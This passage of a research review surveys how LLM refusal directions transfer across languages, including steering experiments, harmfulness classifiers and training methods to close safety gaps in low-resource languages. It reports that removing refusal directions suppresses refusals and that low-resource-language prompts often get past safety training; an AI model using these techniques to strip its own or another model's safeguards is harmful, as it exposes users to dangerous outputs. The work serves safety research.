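*Turning the Spell Around* (2025), by Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, supports this with tests in English. The researchers computed safety directions for four Dolphin models, which their developer had trained to ignore safety. Strengthening these directions made three of the four models refuse less. The researchers then recomputed the directions while the models had instructions to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening the new directions made all four models refuse more, by 22 to 36 points. Since the language was English throughout,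 the poor directions came from a lack of refusals. Repeating this test in Bashkir would show whether the language itself causes any further problem.

### Why a symmetric distance can't be enough

Removing the English direction had a corrected effect of 0.81 in Bashkir, while removing the Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 in English. For Tajik, the two figures are 0.89 and 0.30. As with English and Latvian in RefusEU, no symmetric distance, internal or otherwise, can match both figures for a language pair.

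A forecast would also need to include some property of the source language. In Ivanova's data, this may be how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in that language. The silhouette score for this separation is 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, and the effect of each language's direction on English prompts follows the same order. This is only a hint, because four languages would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24.

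The asymmetry matters less when English is the only source language, as it usually is. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance by 96% in Belarusian, to about 1%, and by about 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova calls the effect weakest in Tajik because the final compliance rate there (43%) is slightly higher than in Bashkir (41%), but compliance fell by the most percentage points in Tajik.

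### Directions that don't align but still work

At the layer where Ivanova computed the English refusal direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular, and the Yoruba direction differed substantially. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel.

Removing the Bashkir direction did nothing in English, as those cosines predict. But adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik, where the cosines seem to predict no effect. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Later layers may trigger refusal whenever a hidden state moves far enough along the English direction, even if Bashkir prompts rarely move it that way by themselves.

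The result also depends on the layer. The comparison above uses layer 30, but the Bashkir signal aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. A low cosine at one layer can therefore mean that the model represents refusal at a different depth in that language.

These results come from one model and three added languages. Ivanova has no native knowledge of those languages and checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Persian. She was least confident about Bashkir, so some of the Bashkir results may reflect poorly translated prompts.

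### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

A larger group reached a more pessimistic conclusion about four African languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated an English safety dataset into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote a second version of each prompt that fits local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English refusal direction each language reproduces:

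retained component = 100 × ( r_en · r_t ) / ( r_en · r_en )

Here r_en is the English direction and r_t is the difference between average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts in the target language. The result equals the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the length of r_t relative to r_en. It is 100% if the directions are identical and negative if they are partly opposite. For example, if the English direction is (4, 3) and the target language's is (2, 1.5), the cosine is 1 but the result is only 50%, because the target direction is half as long.

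These are the retained components for the literal translations, in percent, at layer 16:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and half are negative, mainly because the differences in these languages point in a different direction from the English one. The published cosines imply that they are between 28% and 60% as long as in English, so they would retain that much if they pointed the same way. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama, so unfamiliar cultural references don't explain the loss.

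The results look very different in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studied a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. The directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in English and in the Indian languages had a cosine of 0.90, and the Indian-language directions were about 60% to 67% as long as the English one. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the Indian languages would retain 53% to 60% of the English direction. The two studies used different models and different languages, and either difference could explain the results.

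In the same study, the change in hidden states that accompanied an actual refusal was nearly at right angles to the direction for harm, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. A difference between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore show mainly how a model represents harm rather than refusal, and two languages could share that representation without sharing a tendency to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found harm detectable in Swahili and Amharic too, which is hard to reconcile with the retained components of nearly zero.

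To compare their measurements with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The probability averaged 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages, even though Hausa's retained component was close to zero in every model in the table. However, native speakers who read the answers found that Llama refused relatively well in Swahili, the one case with a substantial retained component. Standard phrases would also miss some refusals, since Qwen2.5 often answered Twi prompts in French, Wolof or Yoruba.

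The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. It did not test adding or removing the English direction, so it doesn't show whether that direction would work in these languages. In Ivanova's experiment, the English direction worked in Bashkir even though the cosine was about zero. Amharic has a further problem, because the models split its words into so many fragments that the hidden states may be distorted before refusal is involved.

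### Exchanging directions between English and Arabic

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested swapping refusal directions between English and Arabic. They permanently changed a model's weights to shift its hidden states towards refusal, using a direction from either English or Arabic prompts. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Language tested | Original model | With English direction | With Arabic direction |
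|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6 | 77.8 | 50.9 |

In Llama, the two directions were almost interchangeable. A third model, Qwen2.5 7B, reached 100% in every case, but it started at 96% in English and 98% in Arabic.

Yi is more informative. The English direction raised refusals in Arabic much more than the Arabic direction did, so the best direction for a language doesn't have to come from that language. The Arabic direction was strong enough to raise refusals in English to 100%, so Arabic prompts in Yi seem to be hard to shift toward refusal, whichever direction the researchers use.

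This also complicates the lesson from Bashkir and Tajik. Yi refused only about a third of Arabic requests, yet its Arabic direction worked perfectly in English. Perhaps refusing a third of requests is enough to compute a good direction, while the 8% to 12% that Qwen refused in Tajik and Bashkir is not. The tests also differ, since Abu Shairah and colleagues strengthened directions, while Ivanova only removed the ones from Bashkir and Tajik. Neither the Llama nor the Yi result includes a count of harmless Arabic requests refused, so some of the gain could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

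*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports that the English refusal direction increases refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa but reduces it in Arabic. The Arabic result is doubtful because Faruna found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests before any intervention, while Wang and colleagues found 84% and Abu Shairah and colleagues 98%. Faruna may have used a different version of the model or failed to detect many Arabic refusals.

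Faruna's data are still worth a look, because they include a measure of internal similarity as well as the effect of a direction. "Drift" is 1 minus the cosine between a model's average hidden states for harmful prompts in English and in the other language. In Llama 3 8B, the results for a direction based on a single internal feature were:

| Language | Drift from English | Change in refusals (points) |
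|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.41 | 70 |
| Igala | 0.55 | 62 |
| Hausa | 0.60 | 53 |
| Arabic | 0.90 | −48 |
| Swahili | 0.95 | 20 |
| Yoruba | 0.95 | 6 |

Languages closer to English inside the model gained more, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between drift and gain. Language family can't explain this, because none of the six languages is related to English.

The data are the weak point. They cover only six languages, and the model already refused 90% of the Arabic requests, which left little room for improvement. The intervention's strength also varied between languages. Faruna's own reading of a sample suggests that, in models of this size, most apparent refusals were statements that the model wasn't sure about the language. The pattern is what one would expect if internal similarity predicted direction transfer, but the experiment needs repeating with better measurements.

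### Unsafe tool calls in five languages

A model that operates software can refuse in words and still issue the harmful command. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for directions associated with unsafe tool calls, which are commands that would carry out a harmful request. They computed one direction per language for Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, giving more weight to the hidden states of requests that more often led to unsafe calls. They tested each direction in all five languages in three models, without executing the calls.

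Shifting the hidden states one way along a direction should make unsafe calls more common, and shifting them the other way should make those calls rarer. Unsafe calls increased as expected in all 20 combinations of different source and target languages for Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B, and in 19 of the 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. They decreased as expected in at least 19 combinations for both Ministral and Llama. The researchers did not test for a decrease in Qwen, which made almost no unsafe calls to begin with.

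Within each model, alignment predicted transfer fairly well. The Spanish and Portuguese directions were the most closely aligned in all three, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.95, and this pair transferred best. The Spanish direction reduced unsafe calls in Portuguese by 48 points in Llama, the largest reduction between any two languages. English and Hindi were the least aligned, with cosines from 0.41 to 0.82, and transferred worst. In Llama, directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls in Hindi by 5 points on average, compared with 40 for the Hindi direction.

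Spanish and Portuguese are also close relatives, so typological or genealogical distance would explain their success just as well. Those distances fit the weak results for English and Hindi less well, because both are Indo-European, like Spanish and Portuguese, while Chinese is unrelated to all four and wasn't among the least aligned. English also did badly as a source in Qwen, where its direction had a smaller effect on Spanish than any other language's direction had on a language other than its own, so English isn't necessarily the centre of a model's safety behaviour.

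Alignment did not explain why the effects differed between models. Ministral had the most closely aligned directions, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects, about 6 points up or down. The researchers had limited each intervention to a strength that preserved legitimate tool use. Ministral's limit for increasing unsafe calls was an eighth of Qwen's, relative to the normal spread of each model's hidden states, and such a weak intervention would have a small effect even if the directions were perfectly aligned.

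A fairer comparison is how much of a direction's effect in its source language remains in other languages. In Ministral, the effect was small, but nearly all of it remained. In Qwen, the effect was much larger and all of it remained, with an average increase of 64 points in other languages and 59 in the source language. In Llama, 57% of the increase and 45% of the decrease remained. By this measure, Ministral's close alignment did coincide with good transfer, and the size of its effects reflects the strength of the intervention more than the languages.

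## Do models miss the harm in low-resource prompts, or see it and still answer?

Both happen, mostly in different languages. In languages a model handles moderately well, its hidden states usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it may still answer many of the harmful ones. In the languages it handles worst, its hidden states still distinguish a blatantly dangerous request from an ordinary one, but often not from a harmless request with similar wording. A measure of internal similarity can detect one of these faults but not the other.

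### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then act on that judgement. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a different direction in the hidden states for each step. Shifting the hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how the model judged the instruction.

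One explanation for the safety gap is that models fail to recognize harm in low-resource languages because their internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap too much. Wang and colleagues proposed an early version, although it fitted Yoruba badly. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared the hidden states of seven models before and after safety training and found large disparities between languages.

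*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) makes the most direct case for overlap. Its central measure is the margin, the distance from harmful prompts to the region that harmless prompts occupy. The margin gap is how much smaller this margin is in another language than in English. Harmful prompts were much less separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages, and the margin gap was "strongly correlated" with attack success rate (ASR).

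The paper then uses the margin gap as a training signal. For each example, training pushes the target language towards the separation that English has. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered ASR in low-resource languages to nearly zero, and often exactly zero, while general performance across languages stayed strong.

That result doesn't prove that overlap caused the original failures. Training that pushes harmful prompts away from harmless ones probably also pushes them closer to the point that triggers a refusal, so it could work even if the model could already tell the prompts apart.

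### Harm that falls short of the threshold

The rival account is that models represent the harm but don't act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extended the PolyRefuse dataset to 23 languages and grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70%, Llama 33% and Qwen 29%.

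To test whether the models represented the harm, the researchers computed a direction from the ten high-resource languages together, using the same method as for a refusal direction. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its final hidden state lies along that direction. Removing the direction from the best layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction influences refusal.

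The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Its AUC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance for all of them, including several in which the models rarely refused.

But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in high-resource ones. When the researchers added the direction, refusals in low-resource languages increased, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages to reach the peak refusal rate. We would expect this if the models refuse only above a certain score and many low-resource prompts fall short of it.

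### One refusal rate, three different faults

An invented example shows how refusal can collapse while separation survives. Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a harmfulness score above 5. Each language has four harmless and four harmful prompts:

| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Harmful prompts refused | AUC | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 7 |
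| Shifted | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Compressed | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 4, 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Mixed | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 4, 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

The model refuses a quarter of harmful prompts in each of the other three languages, so a behavioural test can't distinguish them. In the shifted language, every score is 4 points lower than in English, and lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 would make the model refuse every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. A threshold of 2.5 would do the same for the compressed language. No threshold would do this for the mixed language. At 3.5, the model would refuse three of the four harmful prompts but also one harmless prompt, and refusing all four would mean refusing three harmless ones.

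AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it detects a problem only in the mixed language. The gap between averages also detects the problem in the compressed language, but neither measure detects the shift.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with a high AUC when the margin between their scores is smaller. Aziz and colleagues emphasise that the scores of harmful prompts fall. If the scores of harmless prompts fall by less, the margin shrinks too, and the separability paper would report a margin gap for the same prompts. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so they may have measured the same change in two ways.

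The accounts imply different remedies. A developer can correct a shift with a few examples and no training, but if harmful and harmless prompts are mixed together, the model has to learn to tell them apart.

### What 32 examples can repair

Aziz and colleagues tried a remedy that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. While the model runs, the method adds the harmfulness direction to prompts that the classifier labels harmful and removes it from the rest.

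The table shows average refusal rates, in percent, over the six low-resource languages. The averages for the two versions of the method were calculated for this report from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: no local examples | Harmful: 32 per class | Harmless: original | Harmless: no local examples | Harmless: 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 20.2 |
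| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two existing steering methods, given the same data, did worse. With one, the models refused only 51.9% of harmful prompts, and with the other, they refused 52.8% of harmless ones.

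Llama gives the clearest evidence of a misplaced threshold. With a classifier fitted only to high-resource languages, it refused fewer harmful prompts than it had originally, but once the classifier had local examples, it refused more. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came before the classifier had any local examples.

The method also left many failures, and their causes differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of the unrefused harmful prompts for harmless ones. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, but the model still didn't refuse after the researchers added the direction. Moving the classifier's threshold can't fix failures like these, because the classifier has already caught the prompts. Amharic was the extreme case: the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, but the model still didn't refuse many of them, and these made up 52% of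 all harmful Amharic prompts.

Aziz and colleagues also tested IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Their method raised refusal rates from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. Adding the direction to every prompt, without consulting the classifier, gave slightly higher rates. These increases don't by themselves show that the models had recognised the harm, because adding the direction can make a model refuse almost anything. The classifier missed only about 5% of the prompts, which is better evidence of recognition.

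Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by language family or script in how well calibration examples from one language worked for another, though six languages are too few to rule one out. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well for the other five as for that language, but in Llama they worked much less well for the other five. Swahili and Yoruba both belong to the Niger-Congo family, but how well examples from one worked for the other varied widely between models.

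### Easy and hard comparisons

The high AUCs come from an easy test. PolyRefuse draws its harmful prompts from collections of obviously dangerous requests and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A classifier could tell most of them apart by topic. An earlier abstract of the paper claimed that the direction separated low-resource prompts "nearly as well" as high-resource ones. The current version claims only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

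Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested the stronger claim. They trained classifiers on English hidden states and applied them to nine other languages without any further fitting. The easy test compared harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard test used XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with dangerous prompts that resemble them. These are the AUCs:

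| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: easy | Qwen2.5 7B: hard | Aya Expanse 8B: easy | Aya Expanse 8B: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
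| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Even Amharic scores reasonably well on the easy test, but on the hard test its AUC is close to 0.5, the same as guessing, and the AUCs for Telugu and Swahili drop by about 0.2. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the easy test and 0.53 on the hard one, so superficial differences clearly helped on the easy test.

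To check whether poor translation could explain the drop, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many short strings of letters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same score, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

This check can miss translation errors in XSTest, which often relies on words with both a harmless and a dangerous sense, such as "kill" in a question about killing a frozen computer program. A machine translator may choose the dangerous sense, and translating back would restore the English word "kill" and hide the error. The hidden states would then correctly reflect a prompt whose meaning had changed. Native speakers would need to check the translations before anyone could blame the full drop on the models.

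There are two smaller problems. The hard test replaces the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so the type of harmless prompt isn't the only difference between the two tests. The paper also describes both halves of its XSTest data as safe, which must be a mistake, since their sizes match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

Resource level may not be the direct cause either. It predicted the drop after the researchers accounted for translation quality (a partial correlation of 0.70 in Qwen), but much less once they also accounted for how many tokens the model needs per English word (0.28, which could easily be chance). Tokenization doesn't fully explain the drop, because Qwen splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, yet the drop was far smaller in Hindi.

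Other studies with closely matched prompts find the failures in similar languages. Ifebi and colleagues rewrote each harmful prompt into a harmless one with the same structure and length. Classifiers trained separately in each language to tell the two apart from the model's hidden states reached AUCs of at least 0.85 in the top three resource tiers. Models often complied with harmful prompts in the third tier, so the information about harm in their hidden states was evidently too weak, or in the wrong direction, to trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the distinction faded in late layers, where the AUC approached chance.

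In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan also paired each harmful prompt with a harmless twin. They tested Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. They took harmful prompts that the model had answered, written in five of those languages, and added the harm direction at every step as it generated a new answer. The model then refused 65% of these prompts, but only 4% of the harmless twins. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. So in these languages the model failed mainly after recognizing the harm, which makes sense given that its developers had concentrated on them.

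### Harm without comprehension

Both accounts assume that the model understood the request, which isn't a safe assumption in low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could identify the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Larger and commercial models tend to do better in such comparisons, and the study's remaining groups of models reached 60.1% to 94.7%.

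Aziz and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so some of their "action failures" may be failures of comprehension. They instructed the model that judged the answers to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal unless it clearly refused. So although Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts, it may not have given useful answers to the rest. It also refused 5.4% of harmless Amharic prompts, so its low refusal rate on harmful ones looks more like confusion than a decision to help.

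A high harmfulness score doesn't prove that a model recognised the harm in a prompt. The score might rise because the model recognised one word associated with weapons, even if it didn't understand whether the user wants to build a weapon or read about its history. That would produce good separation on the easy test, poor separation on the hard one and few proper refusals, which is roughly the pattern for Amharic in Qwen.

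### What each account means for internal similarity

If overlap causes the failures, general internal similarity should predict transfer reasonably well. A model that represents a Swahili sentence much like its English translation should preserve most of the sentence's meaning, including whether it is harmful. But the usual retrieval test may be too easy. Finding a translation among 200 unrelated sentences requires little more than recognising the topic, which is also enough to separate dangerous requests from Alpaca instructions. A better test would include candidates that differ from the correct translation only in whether the request is harmful.

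If a shift causes the missed refusals, some of the best general measures will not detect it. In the invented example, subtracting each language's average score makes the shifted language identical to English, even though the model refuses only a quarter of the harmful prompts in that language. CKA and centred cosine both start with this subtraction, so they discard the information about where prompts lie relative to a fixed threshold. Raw cosine keeps that information, but it depends on thousands of dimensions, so a small shift along one direction would hardly change it. A better predictor would be the average harmfulness score of harmful prompts in the target language, compared with the English average.

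In Sarvam-30B, the languages diverge after the layers where they look most alike. The model sends each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, called experts. In a middle layer, the ten experts most associated with harm in English overlapped substantially with those in the Indian languages, with a Jaccard index of 0.43. In the last layer, the index was 0.03, no higher than chance. Similarity in the middle layers could therefore be high in every language without predicting in which ones the model refuses.

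The margin gap and the lower harmfulness scores were also measured in models that had already been through safety training, which may have partly caused them. Researchers could look for a harm direction in a model before safety training, but the refusal threshold may not exist until training creates it.

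## Does making languages more similar inside the model make it safer?

Training a model to represent the same request similarly in every language can make it much safer in the languages it handles worst. But the best experiment didn't test whether the model was just refusing more requests of every kind, and one of its two main models lost some ability in languages other than English. Most other interventions rely on similarity the model already has, or add safety examples in the target languages, so they are weaker evidence that similarity itself improves safety.

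### What an experiment would have to hold constant

Li and colleagues found that toxicity fell most in the languages closest to English inside the model, but plentiful training text could have caused both the similarity and the drop in toxicity. An experiment can rule this out by changing similarity directly. Ideally, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same English safety examples and show both the same text in other languages, but train only one copy to represent translations similarly. They would measure similarity before and after training, then test both copies on harmful and harmless requests.

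A useful control would be a third copy trained to match each Swahili prompt with an unrelated English prompt from the same safety dataset. If it became just as safe, matching meanings couldn't be the reason.

None of the interventions below meets all these conditions. Margin-gap training and the weight editing by Liang and colleagues don't either. They change how a model represents harmful prompts, not how similarly it represents different languages in general.

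### Pulling ten languages toward one direction

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, came closest to testing this. They trained models with DPO on 2,835 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. In a second version, they added a loss that penalises differences between languages. This loss uses translations of the prompts into nine other languages, but no answers in those languages.

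For each prompt, the method takes the hidden state of the last token in the final layer, once per language. It passes these vectors through a linear map, scales each to length 1 and puts them side by side in a matrix. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how much the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If all ten vectors lay along one line, σ₁ would be √10 and the rest would be zero. The loss falls as σ₁ comes to dominate:

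consistency loss = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

total loss = DPO loss + λ × consistency loss

The weight of the new term is λ, and τ sets how sharply the term distinguishes the singular values. With two languages and τ = 0.2, vectors at right angles give two singular values of 1 and a loss of 0.69. If their cosine rises to 0.6, the singular values become 1.26 and 0.63 and the loss falls to 0.04.

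The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 180 held-out requests, for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Language | Qwen: original | Qwen: English DPO | Qwen: DPO and consistency | Gemma: original | Gemma: English DPO | Gemma: DPO and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 98 |
| Arabic | 94 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Bengali | 53 | 71 | 95 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
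| Swahili | 6 | 7 | 93 | 94 | 91 | 96 |
| Urdu | 34 | 51 | 93 | 94 | 93 | 97 |
| Pashto | 21 | 30 | 91 | 41 | 49 | 95 |
| Kurdish | 12 | 17 | 97 | 19 | 17 | 95 |
| Average of all ten | 60 | 66 | 96 | 82 | 82 | 97 |

English DPO alone improved the weakest languages only slightly, and it left the similarities between languages as uneven as before. With the consistency loss, every language reached at least 91%.

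The benefit also extended to Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, although the training included no prompts or answers in these languages. On MultiJail, Qwen's average ASR across the five fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English DPO and to 0.5% with the consistency loss. Gemma's fell from 4.1% to 2.8% and 0.4%, respectively.

### What else the consistency loss could have taught

Both versions learned from the same English answers, so safety answers in other languages can't explain the difference. But only one version's training included prompts in the other nine languages, which roughly tripled the training text, from 0.59 to 1.8 million tokens.

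A bigger concern is that the loss acts on the final hidden state of the last prompt token, which the model uses to choose the first token of its answer. Matching that state across languages may only teach the model to begin its answer to a Kurdish prompt as it would in English, with a refusal. Bu and colleagues did find that the model often replied in English to prompts in low-resource languages. When they applied the loss to earlier layers, safety improved less, even though languages share meaning most in the middle layers. If shared meaning were the main cause of the improvement, applying the loss to the middle layers should have worked at least as well.

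The model may also have learned to treat any text in a weak language as harmful, because every training prompt had drawn an unsafe answer from another model. Bu and colleagues noticed that poor comprehension led the model to block harmful requests. They tested its general knowledge with multiple-choice questions but report no test of how often it refused harmless requests.

Several variants on Qwen2.5 7B show how safety and multilingual knowledge changed together:

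| Training | Safe answers (%) | Multilingual knowledge score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 55.2 |
| English DPO | 66.4 | 54.6 |
| DPO and consistency loss | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| The same, with damaged translations | 96.6 | 45.8 |
| The same, without the linear map | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| DPO and a loss on the cosine of every language pair | 98.1 | 45.9 |

The last two variants constrain the hidden states more strictly. With them, Qwen became slightly safer but lost more of its knowledge in other languages, while its English score stayed close to 76%. This drop isn't inevitable, since Gemma's multilingual score rose from 49.3% to 54.6% with the standard consistency loss.

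Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated sentences, by cutting them short or mixing in irrelevant material, and the model became as safe as it did with undamaged translations. They conclude that safety is a high-level property that tolerates noise. But the result could also mean that the exact meaning of the prompts hardly mattered. The control with mismatched prompts would test this.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The judge for the 180 requests scored each answer from 0 to 10 and had no label for nonsense. It rated only 6% of the original Qwen model's Swahili answers as safe, whereas the same model had an ASR of just 31% in Swahili on MultiJail, where the judge could mark an answer as invalid. Many of the "unsafe" answers on the first test may therefore have been garbled, and replacing them with clear refusals in English would look like a huge gain. The improvement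 on MultiJail is more convincing, since the consistency loss cut the Swahili ASR from 25.1% after English DPO to 0.6%.

### Using similarity the model already has

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LASA* that models often capture the meaning of a harmful request in Swahili, but learn to base refusal on features specific to the languages in their safety data. So their method ties refusal to the layer where the model's representations of different languages are already most similar.

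They find that layer with the silhouette score. For one hidden state, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The method calculates the average score twice at every layer, first grouping each prompt with its translations and then grouping all prompts in the same language. Suppose a Swahili prompt is 2 units from its translations and 5 from the nearest other prompt's group. Its score by meaning is 0.6. If it is also 6 units from other Swahili prompts and 4 from the nearest other language, its score by language is −0.33. The method chooses the layer where the average score by meaning most exceeds the average score by language, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

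Next, a small classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless prompts at that layer, using safety data in English, Chinese and Korean. It gives each prompt a score z, and its loss is −log σ(z) for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one. The language model doesn't change during this step.

Finally, the language model learns to use the score when it answers. The objective comes from KTO, a relative of DPO that labels single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs:

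answer loss = ω × σ( λ × [ log( P(y | x, z) / P_ref(y | x, z) ) − K ] )

Here x is the request, y is the answer, P_ref is the probability from the saved copy of the model, and K is a reference level for how far the model has moved from that copy. The weight ω depends on the label, so that training favours desirable answers. In practice, the score reaches the model as text. If the classifier flags a prompt, the system adds an English instruction to refuse and to reply in the user's language.

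LASA therefore tests whether safety training transfers better through the layer where languages are most similar, without making them more similar. The table shows ASRs in percent, averaged over MultiJail and a translated HarmBench. Every trained version used safety data in the same three languages.

| Training | Llama: all ten languages | Llama: Swahili | Llama: Bengali | Qwen: all ten languages | Qwen: Swahili | Qwen: Bengali |
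|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 | 39.5 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 | 19.5 |
| ORPO, another preference method | 4.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 50.5 | 13.0 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 10.5 |

The fall from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama comes mostly from the safety data, since KTO alone removed 82% of harmful answers and LASA removed 89%. LASA made a much larger difference in Swahili on Qwen. On MultiJail alone, the Swahili ASR was 56% before training, between 44% and 57% after the six standard methods, and 13% after LASA.

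The most relevant ablation keeps the data and the notes the same and moves only the classifier. With the classifier in Llama's final layer, the average ASR was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. Layers near the input also did worse than the chosen layer. This is good evidence that shared representations help refusal transfer, but it isn't conclusive, because layers also differ in how clearly they represent harm in any single language.

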